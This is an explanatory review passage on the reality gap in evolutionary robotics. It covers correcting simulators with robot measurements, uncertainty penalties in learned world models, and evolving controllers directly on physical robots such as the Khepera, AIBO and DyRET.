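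Suppose a controller succeeds in 72% of a thousand simulations. In 20 further situations, each tested both in simulation and on the robot, it succeeds in 75% of the simulations and 60% of the real trials. Subtracting this 15-point gap from 72% gives an estimated success rate of 57% on the robot. Because the situations for the real trials are chosen at random, the estimate has a valid confidence interval however inaccurate the simulator is, although an inaccurate simulator makes the interval wide. With current physics simulators, this method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%.

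That is a modest saving compared with the eleven trials of the quadruped runs, but the correction comes with a guarantee that the transferability approach doesn't offer. The guarantee holds only for one controller chosen beforehand. If an engineer applied a correction like this to a thousand controllers and kept the one with the highest estimate, the optimiser's curse would return.

### Penalising uncertainty inside a learned simulator

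Evolutionary roboticists still treat the transferability approach as a standard response to the reality gap; *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026) is one example. The most similar methods now come from reinforcement learning, and they penalise single moments of a behaviour instead of the whole. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method by Niu and others that combines a little real data with simulated experience and penalises the controller for simulated actions whose results differ strongly from reality. In principle, training can then keep the well-simulated part of a movement and change the rest, whereas a single disparity value for a ten-second walk can't show which part went wrong.

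Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, apply a similar penalty without a physics simulator. They train a world model, here a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands, and then train a walking controller inside it. The network ends in five separate predictors. These tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and to disagree elsewhere, so the spread *u* of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The controller's reward *r* at each step becomes

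*r* − λ*u*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the single score that the multi-objective algorithm avoided, and the choice of λ turned out to matter a great deal for the four-legged ANYmal D:

| Penalty strength λ | Result outside the world model |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 or less | High reward in the world model, then collisions or failure to walk |
| 1.0 | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Standing still or making small, useless movements |

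With a weak penalty, the controller exploited the model's errors, and with a strong one, it stayed where the model's uncertainty was low. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reproduces this trade-off. A stronger penalty lowered the reward in the world model but brought it closer to the reward in a physics simulation.

Li and colleagues also trained a controller from about an hour of data recorded on a physical ANYmal D, roughly 180,000 time steps, and ran it on the robot. They show this in a video but report no success rate. The recording was much longer than the earlier quadruped's eleven ten-second trials, and the robot could collect the data safely only because it already had a controller that let it walk without falling.

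This approach depends on *u* being large where the model is wrong. Singh (2026) tested this on the released model in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. The spread ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step predictions, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected of a well-calibrated estimate.

One cause is that the code makes all five predictors continue from their average prediction after each step, so they can't drift apart as errors build up. When Singh let each continue from its own prediction, the figure rose to 33%. A larger λ in the penalty can make up for a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but here the factor grew with the length of the prediction, so no single λ can correct it. Singh trained no controllers in that study, so the effect on walking is unknown.

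A companion study by Singh (2026), *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, did train controllers, but tested them in a separate physics simulation instead of on hardware. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the released world model on data from that simulation. All 18 then predicted the simulation better than the original model did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet controllers trained in 13 of the copies failed, while controllers trained in the original walked. A plausible reason is that Singh measured accuracy on recorded motion, whereas training pushes a controller toward the states with the highest reward, including states missing from the recordings.

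## Can the simulator be corrected with measurements from the robot?

The transferability approach leaves the simulator's errors in place and predicts which behaviours will transfer poorly to the robot. Researchers can also use measurements from the robot to correct the simulator, so that evolution continues in a more accurate version. John Grefenstette and Connie Ramsey proposed such a system, called anytime learning, in 1992. As Sofge and colleagues describe it, the robot carries a simulator that runs continuously. A learning algorithm evolves control rules in the simulator and gives the robot any new rules that are likely to improve its performance. Meanwhile, the system adjusts the simulator's parameters to match reality more closely.

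In Grefenstette and Ramsey's example, a predator robot chased a prey robot whose speed could change. *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) points out that the predator could detect this change directly, so the system only had to copy it into the simulator. Most simulator errors are harder to find. A robot usually has no sensor to detect how its mass is distributed or whether part of a leg has come off. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, developed a method for inferring such facts from how the robot moves.

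### Evolving simulators and tests together

Their estimation-exploration algorithm has two populations. One consists of candidate simulators, each of which might be a list of leg lengths, masses or sensor delays for a physics engine. The other consists of tests, meaning actions that the robot could perform. The procedure is a loop:

1. Run a test on the robot and record its sensor readings. The first test can be random.
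2. Evolve the simulators. Each one's score depends on how well it reproduces the recordings from all the tests so far.
3. Evolve a new test. Run each candidate test in several of the best simulators, and favour tests on which their predictions differ most.
4. Run the winning test on the robot, add the recording to the data, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the simulators are accurate enough or the allotted physical trials run out. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm then evolves a controller in the best simulator.

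In its simplest form, a simulator's error after *n* tests is

error = (1/*n*) Σ |real reading in test *i* − simulated reading in test *i*|

Comparing the simulator's sensor readings with the robot's moment by moment often fails when the robot is moving. Two nearly identical machines soon go out of sync, so even a good simulator can have a large error. Bongard and Lipson therefore used a measure based on rolling averages of the readings.

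A small example shows why disagreement makes a test informative. Suppose a robot can measure only the tilt of its body, to within about a degree. Four simulators, A to D, fit all the recordings so far but attach the legs in different places. They make these predictions for three possible actions:

| Action | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bend all the legs slightly | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
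| Push down with one leg | 12° | 12° | −3° | −3° |
| Push down with two legs | 12° | 4° | −3° | −11° |

Bending all the legs can't distinguish between the simulators, because their errors will rise by the same amount whatever the robot does. Pushing down with one leg will probably rule out two of them. Pushing down with two legs can narrow them to one, since a measured tilt of 4° would leave only B.

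The example also shows that the algorithm can miss a flaw shared by all its simulators. If the real robot tilted by 5° when it bent all its legs, that would reveal something missing from all four simulators. But because they agree about this action, the algorithm would not favor it.

Bongard and Lipson tested the value of disagreement between models without using a robot. Each of 30 hidden machines accepted some strings of ten 0s and 1s and rejected others, and the algorithm had to work out the machine's rules by submitting strings. When it chose strings on which its candidate models disagreed, it usually produced a perfect model after about 200 of the 1,024 possible strings, significantly fewer than random choice needed for most of the machines. This method helped with machines that gave one answer nearly every time, because it found more of the strings that produced the rare answer.

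A test can also be too difficult. If the robot thrashes about and no simulator comes close to reproducing the result, all of them score about equally badly, and selection can do little to separate better simulators from worse ones. Bongard and Lipson met this problem in later experiments. One of their remedies was to set such a test aside until the simulators were accurate enough to reproduce its result. This keeps the search going, but if all the simulators lack something that the result depends on, the test may never be used again, even though it provides the best evidence of what is missing.

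### Five trials on a stand-in robot

When Bongard and Lipson applied the method to walking, they tested the controller that walked farthest in the current simulator each time, instead of selecting tests for disagreement. They expected successive rounds to produce different gaits and therefore new information.

Testing the current winner on the robot is a good way to catch simulator exploits. If a gait travels far because of an error in the simulator, the trial produces a recording that the simulator can't reproduce, and the next simulators have to match it. This automates what Karl Sims did by hand when he repaired his simulator after watching his creatures.

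The "robot" in this experiment was a second simulation. It had four legs and a neural network with 68 evolved weights. It differed from the starting simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the delays of its eight sensors, so each candidate simulator was defined by 17 numbers.

Over 50 runs, the stand-in robot at first travelled about half as far as the simulator predicted. After about five trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a separate demonstration, Bongard and Lipson transferred a controller to a stand-in that had lost a lower leg and simply continued evolving it there. About 3,000 evaluations recovered only about 70% of its performance.

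The corrected simulators had nearly all the sensor delays right but still had most of the masses wrong, probably because a delay shows up directly in a sensor's readings, while a mass affects them only indirectly. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006) say in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* that the simulators evolved in this experiment capture well only what matters for the task.

That is enough for the gait the robot is using, but it may not be enough for the next one. Bongard and Lipson give the example of a touch sensor on a heavy leg that always drags along the ground. The sensor stays on, so its delay doesn't affect the data. If evolution later finds a gait that lifts the leg, the simulator's prediction will depend on that delay, which no test has measured.

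The experiment also favoured the method because the stand-in robot was simulated with the same physics as the candidate simulators. It differed from them only in quantities that evolution could adjust, so a perfect correction always existed.

### A robot that inferred its own body

In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson tried the method on a physical robot with four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot had to work out how its own parts were connected. A candidate simulator, or self-model, could be any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees. The robot began with a random action. The algorithm then evolved 15 self-models to explain the recorded tilt, and chose a next action on which their predictions differed. Each run used 16 physical actions.

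They compared this with two simpler procedures that had the same number of actions and about the same amount of computing. One performed 16 random actions and then fitted the self-models to all the data at once. The other alternated between acting and modelling, as the full method did, but chose its actions at random. Each procedure had 30 runs:

| Choice of actions | Correct body plans | Mean error of best self-model |
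| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, all before modelling | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm |
| Random, alternating with modelling | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm |
| Chosen for disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm |

Choosing actions on which the models disagreed clearly reduced the error. Whether it also produced more correct body plans is less certain, since a gap as large as 13 to 7 would arise by chance about one time in six. Alternating between acting and modelling made no difference by itself. Even with the full method, 17 of the 30 runs ended with the wrong body plan.

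A robot with no information about its own shape can't check whether its self-model is right. The researchers used agreement among the self-models as a proxy for accuracy, which worked moderately well (the rank correlation was about 0.43). They picked the run with the most agreement and used its best self-model, which had the right body plan. The later walking results therefore came from the best of 30 runs, which took 480 physical actions in total. A typical run of 16 actions would have given the robot a worse model.

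They then evolved 30 gaits in this self-model and ran each on the robot. The gaits showed a clear trend of forward movement, unlike 30 random behaviours. But the distances differed from the predictions, and the researchers suspected that the causes were friction and moments when a symmetrical posture could give way in either direction. A reality gap remained, although a model built from tilt readings alone was good enough to produce walking without further trials.

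Next the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 cm. The robot had no sensor for this damage, but its movements no longer matched the self-model, and the loop started again. After 16 more actions, the average error in the inferred length of the damaged leg was 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the two random procedures. Evolution in the updated model then produced a different gait that moved the damaged robot forward.

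The second search was much narrower than the first because the researchers fixed the body plan the robot had already inferred and let the algorithm change only the sizes of the limbs. A change in limb size can represent a missing leg part well, but not a loose joint or a weak motor.

In their retrospective *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience*, Bongard and Lipson (2014) call this ability resilience, meaning that the robot abandons a behaviour that has stopped working and generates a new one. They distinguish it from robustness, where the same behaviour keeps working despite noise or change. Domain randomisation mostly aims at robustness.

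### Correcting the simulator from fitness alone

Juan Cristóbal Zagal and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar used less information from the robot in their Back to Reality method. It compares only the fitness of a behaviour in simulation with its fitness on the robot, and ignores the rest of the sensor record. The method combines three searches. One improves controllers in simulation, another improves them on the robot, and a third adjusts the simulator's parameters *p* to reduce the difference in fitness. For a set of controllers *c*, the third search tries to minimise a quantity of this kind:

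Σ |*F*(real, *c*) − *F*(simulated, *c*, *p*)|

Correcting the simulator by comparing simulated and real fitness is convenient because an evolutionary experiment measures fitness anyway. Researchers don't have to decide how to compare two long sensor recordings, and no search time is wasted on errors that don't affect fitness.

Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar tested the method on the AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog, and developed a gait and a way of kicking a ball. Buckingham and Bongard report in *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* that the method produced gaits more than twice as fast as one developed by hand. These results show that the whole procedure can work on a physical robot, but not how much correcting the simulator contributed, since the method also improved controllers directly on the robot.

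A single fitness value can also have several explanations. Suppose a gait covers 20 cm a second in simulation and 15 on the robot. A more slippery floor or weaker motors might explain the difference. Adjusting the simulator for either one could make it match the measured speed, but the two corrected simulators would predict different speeds for a gait that depends heavily on grip and puts little load on the motors. Testing more kinds of gait narrows down the explanations, as long as the gaits lose speed on the robot for different reasons.

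### How far a few measurements can reach

All these methods assume that measurements of a few behaviours can make a simulator accurate for the behaviours evolution will find next. This can work well when the simulator's equations are right and only some values in them are unknown.

Bongard's *Synthesizing Physically-Realistic Environmental Models from Robot Exploration* gives an example, again entirely in simulation. A wheeled robot drove slowly over a field of boulders and recorded how much it tilted. The algorithm then evolved a model of the terrain with two unknowns, the number of boulders and their size. It compared how much time the robot spent at each angle, rather than the tilt at each moment.

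The models usually had the right boulder size but the wrong number of boulders. Bongard took two of the models and drove a simulated copy of the robot across each at increasing speeds. Both correctly predicted that the robot would start to tip over at nine wheel revolutions a second. The original drive had used at most 0.6 revolutions a second, so the prediction held at fifteen times the highest speed in the data. The models could not have been used to plan a path between the boulders, because they did not record where the boulders were.

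This extrapolation was possible because the terrain and its models used the same physics engine. The equations for tipping over were already correct, so the slow drive only had to provide a value to use in them.

When an effect is missing from the equations, a measurement can make a simulator match the tested behaviour and still leave it ranking the others wrongly. Suppose a robot takes *f* steps a second, and faster steps make its feet slip more. Over ten seconds, its real distance in metres is

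*d* = 10*f* − 2*f*²

The simulator leaves out slipping and calculates the distance *d* from the step rate *f* as *d* = *kf*, where *k* is its only adjustable number. In a trial at one step a second, the robot covers 8 m, so the algorithm sets *k* to 8. The simulator now predicts this gait exactly, but evolution in it will choose the fastest steps allowed. If the limit is four a second, the simulator predicts 32 m, while the real robot slips and covers only 8 m.

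With this result added to the data, the value of *k* that best fits both trials by least squares is about 2.4, and the simulator predicts about 9.4 m for the fast gait. This nearly matches the distance the robot covered, but the simulator still ranks the fastest gait first, as it would with any positive *k*. So even when it predicts that gait's distance accurately, it will never select the robot's best gait, which takes 2.5 steps a second and covers 12.5 m.

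Adding a term for slipping would solve the problem, and the two trials would then be enough to find both numbers. But someone has to think of slipping first, just as the designer of a minimal simulation has to think of what to vary.

Bongard and Lipson's experiments on damage show how much it can matter whether the algorithm can describe a problem exactly. They gave a simulated four-legged robot 13 different problems and let the algorithm describe each as a combination of faults in the robot's body parts, joints, sensors and motors. An exact description was available for only ten of the problems, and the robot's performance improved significantly within ten trials in nine of those. Its performance improved significantly in only one of the other three.

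Their algorithm can indicate that the simulators are missing an effect. If no simulator can reproduce all the recordings, they advise reconsidering what the simulators can represent. This is useful when the mismatch is large, but less so if the recordings contain no trace of the effect or if a wrong parameter value can reproduce it well enough, as a low *k* did with slipping.

Other errors come from how the software calculates motion. Bongard and Lipson note in their retrospective that a neural network may adapt to the interval at which the simulator updates. Changing the simulated leg lengths or masses won't remove this exploit, because the interval isn't part of the robot's body.

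Even when the equations are right, evolution can still exploit a corrected simulator, because the correction reduces its errors without removing them. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the winner's score in the more accurate simulator was still twice its true fitness. The remaining errors are also likely to be largest for behaviours unlike those tested, and selection can still favour those behaviours.

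*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) objects that the 2006 method evolves a gait in its self-model with nothing to stop the gait from exploiting the model's remaining errors. The paper also objects that the method may spend trials improving parts of the model that the task doesn't need, and that building an accurate self-model usually takes many more tests, citing about 240 for one six-legged robot and 400 for a robot arm.

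"Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm" left the self-model uncorrected and evolved gaits predicted to transfer to a physical six-legged robot with missing legs, broken legs or failed motors. With 25 tests on the robot and about 20 minutes per run, this consistently gave substantially better results than the paper's own version of the self-modelling algorithm. The method had an easier problem to solve, because a robot can avoid using a damaged leg without working out exactly what is wrong with it.

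### Learned corrections

Modern methods often use a neural network to learn the correction, so that the designer doesn't have to name each missing effect. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues applied this idea to humanoid robots that imitate recorded human movements. They trained controllers in simulation, ran them on the robot and recorded the results. They then trained a network to alter the commands sent to the simulated motors, so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had. Finally, they trained the controllers further in this corrected simulator and ran them on the robot without the correcting network.

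Such a network can represent effects that no existing parameter covers, including some that nobody has identified. It acts only through the motors, so it can reproduce a weak motor directly but can only approximate a slipping foot by moving the joints differently. For the physical robot, a Unitree G1, the team corrected only the four ankle joints.

Flexibility also makes the correction less certain away from the data. In the example of the slipping robot, two trials could determine the whole relationship if the correction were an equation with two unknown numbers, but a large network could fit the same trials and still predict almost anything for 2.5 steps a second. *ASAP* reduces this danger by training the controller to follow a given movement, which keeps it fairly close to the recordings. An evolutionary search that rewards only distance travelled can move much further from them.

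Better predictions don't ensure better controllers, since most of Singh's retrained world models produced controllers that failed. A partial remedy, suggested by Bongard and Lipson's loop, is to run the failed controllers on the robot, add those recordings to the data and retrain. Each round then corrects the model errors that the last controller exploited, but it requires more physical trials and possibly causes more falls.

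### Fitting the robot to the simulator

Buckingham and Bongard extend correction to a chain of simulators. The chain starts with a fast, crude simulator, continues through slower, more realistic ones, and ends with a physical robot. Controllers move up the chain as they improve, and data from each stage can improve the simulator before it.

They built only the first two stages, both in simulation. The task was to move along a line and intercept two approaching objects, one after the other. In the crude simulator, the robot moved at exactly the speed its controller commanded. In the realistic one, it had mass and momentum, and its wheels could slip. Evolution determined whether each test case was skipped, run in the crude simulator or run in the realistic one, and selection favoured greater use of the realistic one.

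Buckingham and Bongard compared the chain with evolution in the realistic simulator alone, giving each 13 hours of simulation time. The chain did significantly better at the end in two of eleven comparisons, both with 30 test cases, the largest number they tried. In one, evolution could also adjust the floor's friction, and in the other it could adjust the friction, the size of the wheels and the strength of the motors' response. One such result in eleven comparisons could easily be luck.

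These adjustments corrected the realistic simulator to suit controllers from the crude one, the reverse of what Bongard and Lipson did in 2005. When evolution could adjust all three quantities, runs that used the crude simulator ended with more friction on average, perhaps because wheels that rarely slip behave more like the crude robot. An engineer could adjust a physical robot similarly by fitting different wheels or retuning the motors, but usually could not change the floor's friction.

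## Does evolving on the physical robot remove the problem?

Evolving on the physical robot rules out simulator exploits because there is no simulator. Each candidate's score reflects the effects of slipping feet, uneven sensors and slow motors, which a simulator might model incorrectly. Several groups worked this way despite the long running times. Their controllers worked on the robots they had evolved on, but some depended on a particular robot or floor, and the fitness measurements could still be wrong.

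### A Khepera alone in its corridor

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved obstacle avoidance entirely on a real Khepera robot. The robot moved around a looping corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. A light cable with rotating contacts connected it to a workstation that ran the evolutionary algorithm and the neural networks.

Each generation had 80 candidates, and each candidate drove the robot for 80 movements of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then drove at random for five seconds, so that the next candidate would be less likely to benefit or suffer from where the last one had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and a hundred generations took 65 hours and 8,000 physical trials.

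The robot could measure its own fitness, so nobody had to watch it. It used the obstacle-avoidance formula that Jakobi and colleagues quote, taking the speed and straightness terms from its wheels and the proximity term from its infrared sensors.

By about the fiftieth generation the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching the walls. They also outperformed a well-known hand-designed controller, which gets stuck when an obstacle activates matching sensors on the left and right equally. The evolved networks escaped such positions because their recurrent connections made the motors depend partly on what the robot had just been doing.

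The evolved robots never exceeded 48 mm a second, although they were capable of 80, even when evolution continued to the 200th generation. Floreano and Mondada explain this by the 300-millisecond interval between sensor readings. At full speed the robot would travel 24 mm between readings, in a corridor that left it only a few centimetres to spare. Evolution on the physical robot produced a suitable speed without anyone measuring the update interval, the sensor range or the wheel response, all of which an engineer would have had to get right in a simulator.

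Floreano and Mondada then tried some of the best controllers in other rooms, in full sunlight, among unfamiliar objects and on other Khepera robots. They report that the controllers succeeded every time, but don't give the number of trials. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, they used the same approach for the harder task of returning to a battery charger, again without human intervention.

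### A robot dog that measures its own speed

Walking robots are harder to run unattended, because they fall over and somebody has to measure how far they went. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) solved both problems for Sony's AIBO and an earlier prototype. The robot worked in a walled area with a strip of coloured cloth at each end. It turned until its camera was centred on a strip, measured the distance with a sensor in its head, and ran towards the strip for seven seconds. Then it found the strip again and measured the remaining distance and the angle. Fitness was speed multiplied by a score for straightness, averaged over three trials. A robot that fell scored zero for that trial and got up using a hand-written routine.

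Evolution adjusted 20 numbers that set the prototype's posture and leg movement. The best gaits Sony's engineers had made by hand covered 5 and 6 metres a minute. After 330 evaluations of about two minutes each, evolution had produced a pace (a gait in which the legs on one side move together) that covered 10.2 metres a minute. An evolved trot reached 6.5, although it dragged a third leg along the ground.

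These gaits often behaved quite differently on another robot of the same model or on another surface. Hornby and colleagues suspected that the smooth carpet was too easy, so for the first consumer AIBO they laid six plastic rods across the robot's path. When the robot took low steps, it caught its feet and fell, so evolution came to favour higher steps. They did three runs with rods and three without, and each run took about 25 hours for 500 evaluations.

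They then tested the best gait from each condition on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait evolved with rods was faster on all four. This compares only two gaits, so it is modest evidence that rods help in general. A further run that started from one of the better gaits produced a trot of 9 metres a minute, which passed Sony's quality checks and went into the consumer AIBO.

### Eight robots that exchange genes

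One robot can test only one candidate at a time. Mataric and Cliff gave a deliberately exaggerated example in which a hundred generations of a hundred candidates would take about five years. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) point out in *Embodied Evolution* that a hundred robots working in parallel would cut this to 18 days. They built eight robots and did without the central computer that normally chooses the parents.

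Their robots were 12 cm across and had to reach a lamp in the middle of a pen. Strips of steel tape on the floor supplied the power. Each robot's controller had just four weights, whole numbers from −8 to 7, which gives 65,536 possible controllers. Evolution happened while the robots worked:

1. When a robot reached the lamp, a beacon above it signalled success. The robot added 127 points to its "energy", a running score between 10 and 255, and a built-in routine drove it to a random place at the edge of the pen.
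2. Every robot broadcast one of its weights from time to time, sometimes changed by 1, to any robot within about 4 cm. The higher its energy, the more often it broadcast, and each broadcast cost it one point.
3. A robot that received a weight might overwrite its own with it. It was more likely to do so if its energy was low.

A robot with an energy of 10 accepts about 96% of the weights it receives, while one with an energy of 250 accepts only about 2%. Successful controllers therefore spread through the group, even though no robot has information about any other's performance.

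Runs lasted 140 minutes. By the end, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than robots with the best weights the researchers had found by hand. The researchers put the probability that evolution was really better at 0.935, just short of the usual 95% standard. The robots checked their light sensors infrequently, so the hand-designed controller had to drive below top speed to avoid overshooting. Many of the evolved robots approached the lamp in loops, which looks less efficient but meant they could go faster. As with the Khepera, evolution seems to have fitted the behaviour to the timing of the hardware.

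The running score is an odd measure of fitness because a robot keeps its energy when it accepts a new weight. A poor new controller may therefore benefit for a while from the old one's successes. Keeping the energy saves time if the two controllers are similar. A robot's location also matters, since one that never comes close to others can't pass anything on. Watson and colleagues warn that selection for meeting other robots could interfere with selection for the task.

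### Evolving leg length on the robot

A research group in Oslo extended evolution on the physical robot to the body. Their four-legged robot, DyRET, has motors that lengthen or shorten its thighs and shins at about a millimetre a second, which is too slow to help during a step but fast enough to change the body between trials. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) evolved two leg lengths and eight gait settings together. Motion capture cameras measured the robot's speed, and a sensor in its body measured how much it shook. The algorithm, NSGA-II, kept the best compromises between speed and stability.

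They did three runs at the motors' full 14.8 volts and three at 12 volts, which reduced the motors' strength and speed by about a fifth. Each run took about an hour and had only 64 evaluations. The robots used on average 50% of the adjustable leg length at full voltage and 35% at low voltage. Shorter legs act like a lower gear, giving up speed for force, so this is a sensible response to weaker motors. Only the shins got shorter, though, and the thighs were generally longer at low voltage.

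The researchers also took five gaits evolved at full voltage and tested each again on a different day, ten times at each voltage. The speeds are in metres a minute:

| Score during evolution | Retest at 14.8 volts | Retest at 12 volts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.62 |
| 5.56 | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| 7.31 | 7.15 | 4.60 |
| 8.78 | 8.96 | 5.59 |

The first two columns are the best evidence in this group of experiments for the benefit of evolving on hardware. The scores from evolution held up to within about 3%, whereas the simulated quadruped gaits of Mouret and colleagues lost two thirds of their distance on the robot. The last column shows that a small change to the robot can end this agreement. With motors a fifth weaker, the two fastest gaits lost more than a third of their speed.

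Evolving again at the lower voltage improved speed only slightly. The fastest robots from those runs reached just over 6 metres a minute, while the best gait evolved at full voltage reached 5.6 at the lower voltage without any adaptation.

*Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports a longer experiment, which compared evolution on a hard carpet with evolution on a soft one into which the feet sank. Each run evolved 18 settings over 256 evaluations, with five runs on each carpet. The researchers alternated between the carpets so that wear on the robot would affect both equally. The robots evolved on the hard carpet had shins of every length. On the soft carpet, only one of the 52 best compromises used more than 40% of the available shin length, probably because walking on a soft surface takes more force.

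They then tested twelve of the evolved robots 20 times on each of these carpets and on each of two new ones. Performance on the new hard carpet was close to performance on the old hard one, and the two soft carpets also gave similar results to each other. This suggests that results carry over between similar floors. The analysis measured how similar each robot's performance was on different floors and didn't compare the robots with one another, so it doesn't show that a body evolved on soft carpet is better there than one evolved on hard carpet.

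### A circuit that depended on its chip

In *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible*, Nygaard, Howard and Glette (2020) argue that the best solutions often exploit the dynamics of the robot and the peculiarities of its surroundings. Evolving on the physical robot can find such solutions, which the transferability approach tends to miss. But exploiting a peculiarity of the surroundings helps only if it is still present when the robot is used.

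The extreme case is an electronic circuit. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of many small cells whose functions and connections a user can set by loading a file. Thompson loaded each candidate into a real chip and scored the chip's output. The circuit had no clock and no external components (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). An engineer would normally want one or the other, because the cells react in billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

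Evolution found a circuit that did this with an area of just 100 cells. According to the circuit diagram, some of these cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They must have acted on their neighbours through some physical effect that digital designers normally ignore. A digital logic simulator would have left out this effect, so the circuit could not have evolved in one.

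The same effects made the circuit fragile. It was reliable only over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution. Its performance also dropped when Thompson loaded it into a different part of the same chip, although further evolution soon repaired it. It might not work on a second chip of the same model either, since no two chips are physically identical. Thompson had used no simulator, but the circuit depended on one area of one chip at certain temperatures, much as a controller evolved in simulation can depend on its simulator, because selection never penalised dependence on a property that was present in every trial.

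This is overfitting to one physical set-up. The AIBO gaits that changed on another carpet and the gantry controllers that failed when the light changed are milder examples. The Khepera controllers worked on other robots and in other rooms, so they seem to have avoided it. One likely reason is that they used their sensors all the time and could correct small errors. The AIBO gaits used no sensor feedback while running, and Hornby and colleagues thought adding some might help.

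Some support for this comes from the Oslo robot. Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues (2019), in *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion*, evolved two similar controllers in simulation, one of which used force sensors in the feet to adjust the timing of each leg. The controller with sensors kept nearly all its simulated performance on the real robot and coped better with new surfaces, while the one without feedback performed much worse there than in simulation.

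The other remedy is to vary the hardware trials, as the rods did for the AIBO. Jakobi's argument for varying a simulation between trials applies equally here, but variation takes more work in a laboratory because a person has to change the carpet to alter the floor friction, which a program can do almost instantly for each trial.

Even a varied laboratory may differ from the place where the robot will work. Watson and colleagues concede that their powered floor is one such difference, and that someone still has to identify which features of the environment matter. Nygaard, Howard and Glette conclude that only a robot that keeps evolving during use escapes the problem. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that controllers evolved to return to a battery charger adapted very rapidly to important changes in their surroundings when evolution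 continued. However, a robot that tries out new controllers at work will sometimes try bad ones.

### Wrong scores from real sensors

A physical trial produces real behaviour, but the algorithm selects using only a measurement of it. Selection therefore favours measurement errors that raise a score, just as it favours simulator errors that do so. Hornby and colleagues encountered this early on, when the AIBO's distance sensor sometimes gave a poor gait a much higher score than it deserved. Their algorithm replaced a gait only when another scored higher, so the overrated gait stayed in the population, repeatedly became a parent, and pulled the search towards bad settings. To correct this, they retested a gait after it had been a parent four times.

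As with a simulator, repeating the test doesn't remove an error that recurs every time. The Khepera's formula, for example, rewards the robot for turning its wheels, not for the distance it covers. If the robot pushed against an object too dark for its infrared sensors to detect and its wheels slipped, it would get an excellent score each time. This didn't happen in the corridor, where the robot could easily sense the light-blue walls.

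Evolution on the physical robot can also go wrong when fitness measures the wrong quantity, even if the measurement is accurate. Nygaard and colleagues selected for both speed and stability because selecting for speed alone favours gaits on the brink of falling, and selecting for stability alone favours robots that hardly move.

Measurement error can also stop evolution. The prototype AIBO often turned slightly when it switched to a new gait, before the timed run began, so it lost points for straightness even if it then ran straight. Once the best gaits were all fast, their scores differed mostly by luck, and the population stopped improving.

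### The cost of physical trials

Most of these experiments could run only a few hundred evaluations, and several needed a person nearby:

| Experiment | Evaluations per run | Length of run | Human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floreano and Mondada, Khepera | 8,000 | 65 hours | None during the run |
| Hornby and colleagues, AIBO | 500, with three trials each | 25 hours | None for scoring |
| Watson and colleagues, eight robots | Continuous | 140 minutes | Frequent maintenance |
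| Nygaard and colleagues, two voltages | 64 | About 1 hour | Every one to five minutes |
| Nygaard and colleagues, two carpets | 256 | About 2 hours | After every walk |

In the carpet experiment, an operator carried the robot back to the start after each walk and let it cool down whenever a motor passed 60°C. Wear costs money and also distorts the results, because later candidates score lower as the robot slowly deteriorates. Wear seems to have been minor in this experiment, since the first and last runs on each carpet both produced some of the best robots.

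For comparison, Nordmoen and colleagues did 20 simulated runs for each of the two controllers, with 2,510 evaluations in each run. At 20 seconds per evaluation, the real robot would have had to walk for 23 days without a break.

With so few trials, the designer has to make the search easier. The Khepera started from random weights, but a legged robot that starts this way mostly falls. Hornby and colleagues used their experience with hand-made gaits to choose the starting ranges, and replaced any random gait that made the robot fall. They had to try 84 random pace gaits to find 30 that stayed upright. The Oslo group used a controller with foot placement already built in. They kept a more flexible controller for simulation, because finding a stable gait with it took too many evaluations.

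These choices make hardware evolution practical, but they leave less for evolution to discover. With so small a search, it is unclear how much evolution contributes. Nygaard and colleagues did not compare it with trying settings at random, which they list as future work. In the T-maze experiment, the search on the robot did worse than plain simulation, but it had few trials and lacked the help of such choices.

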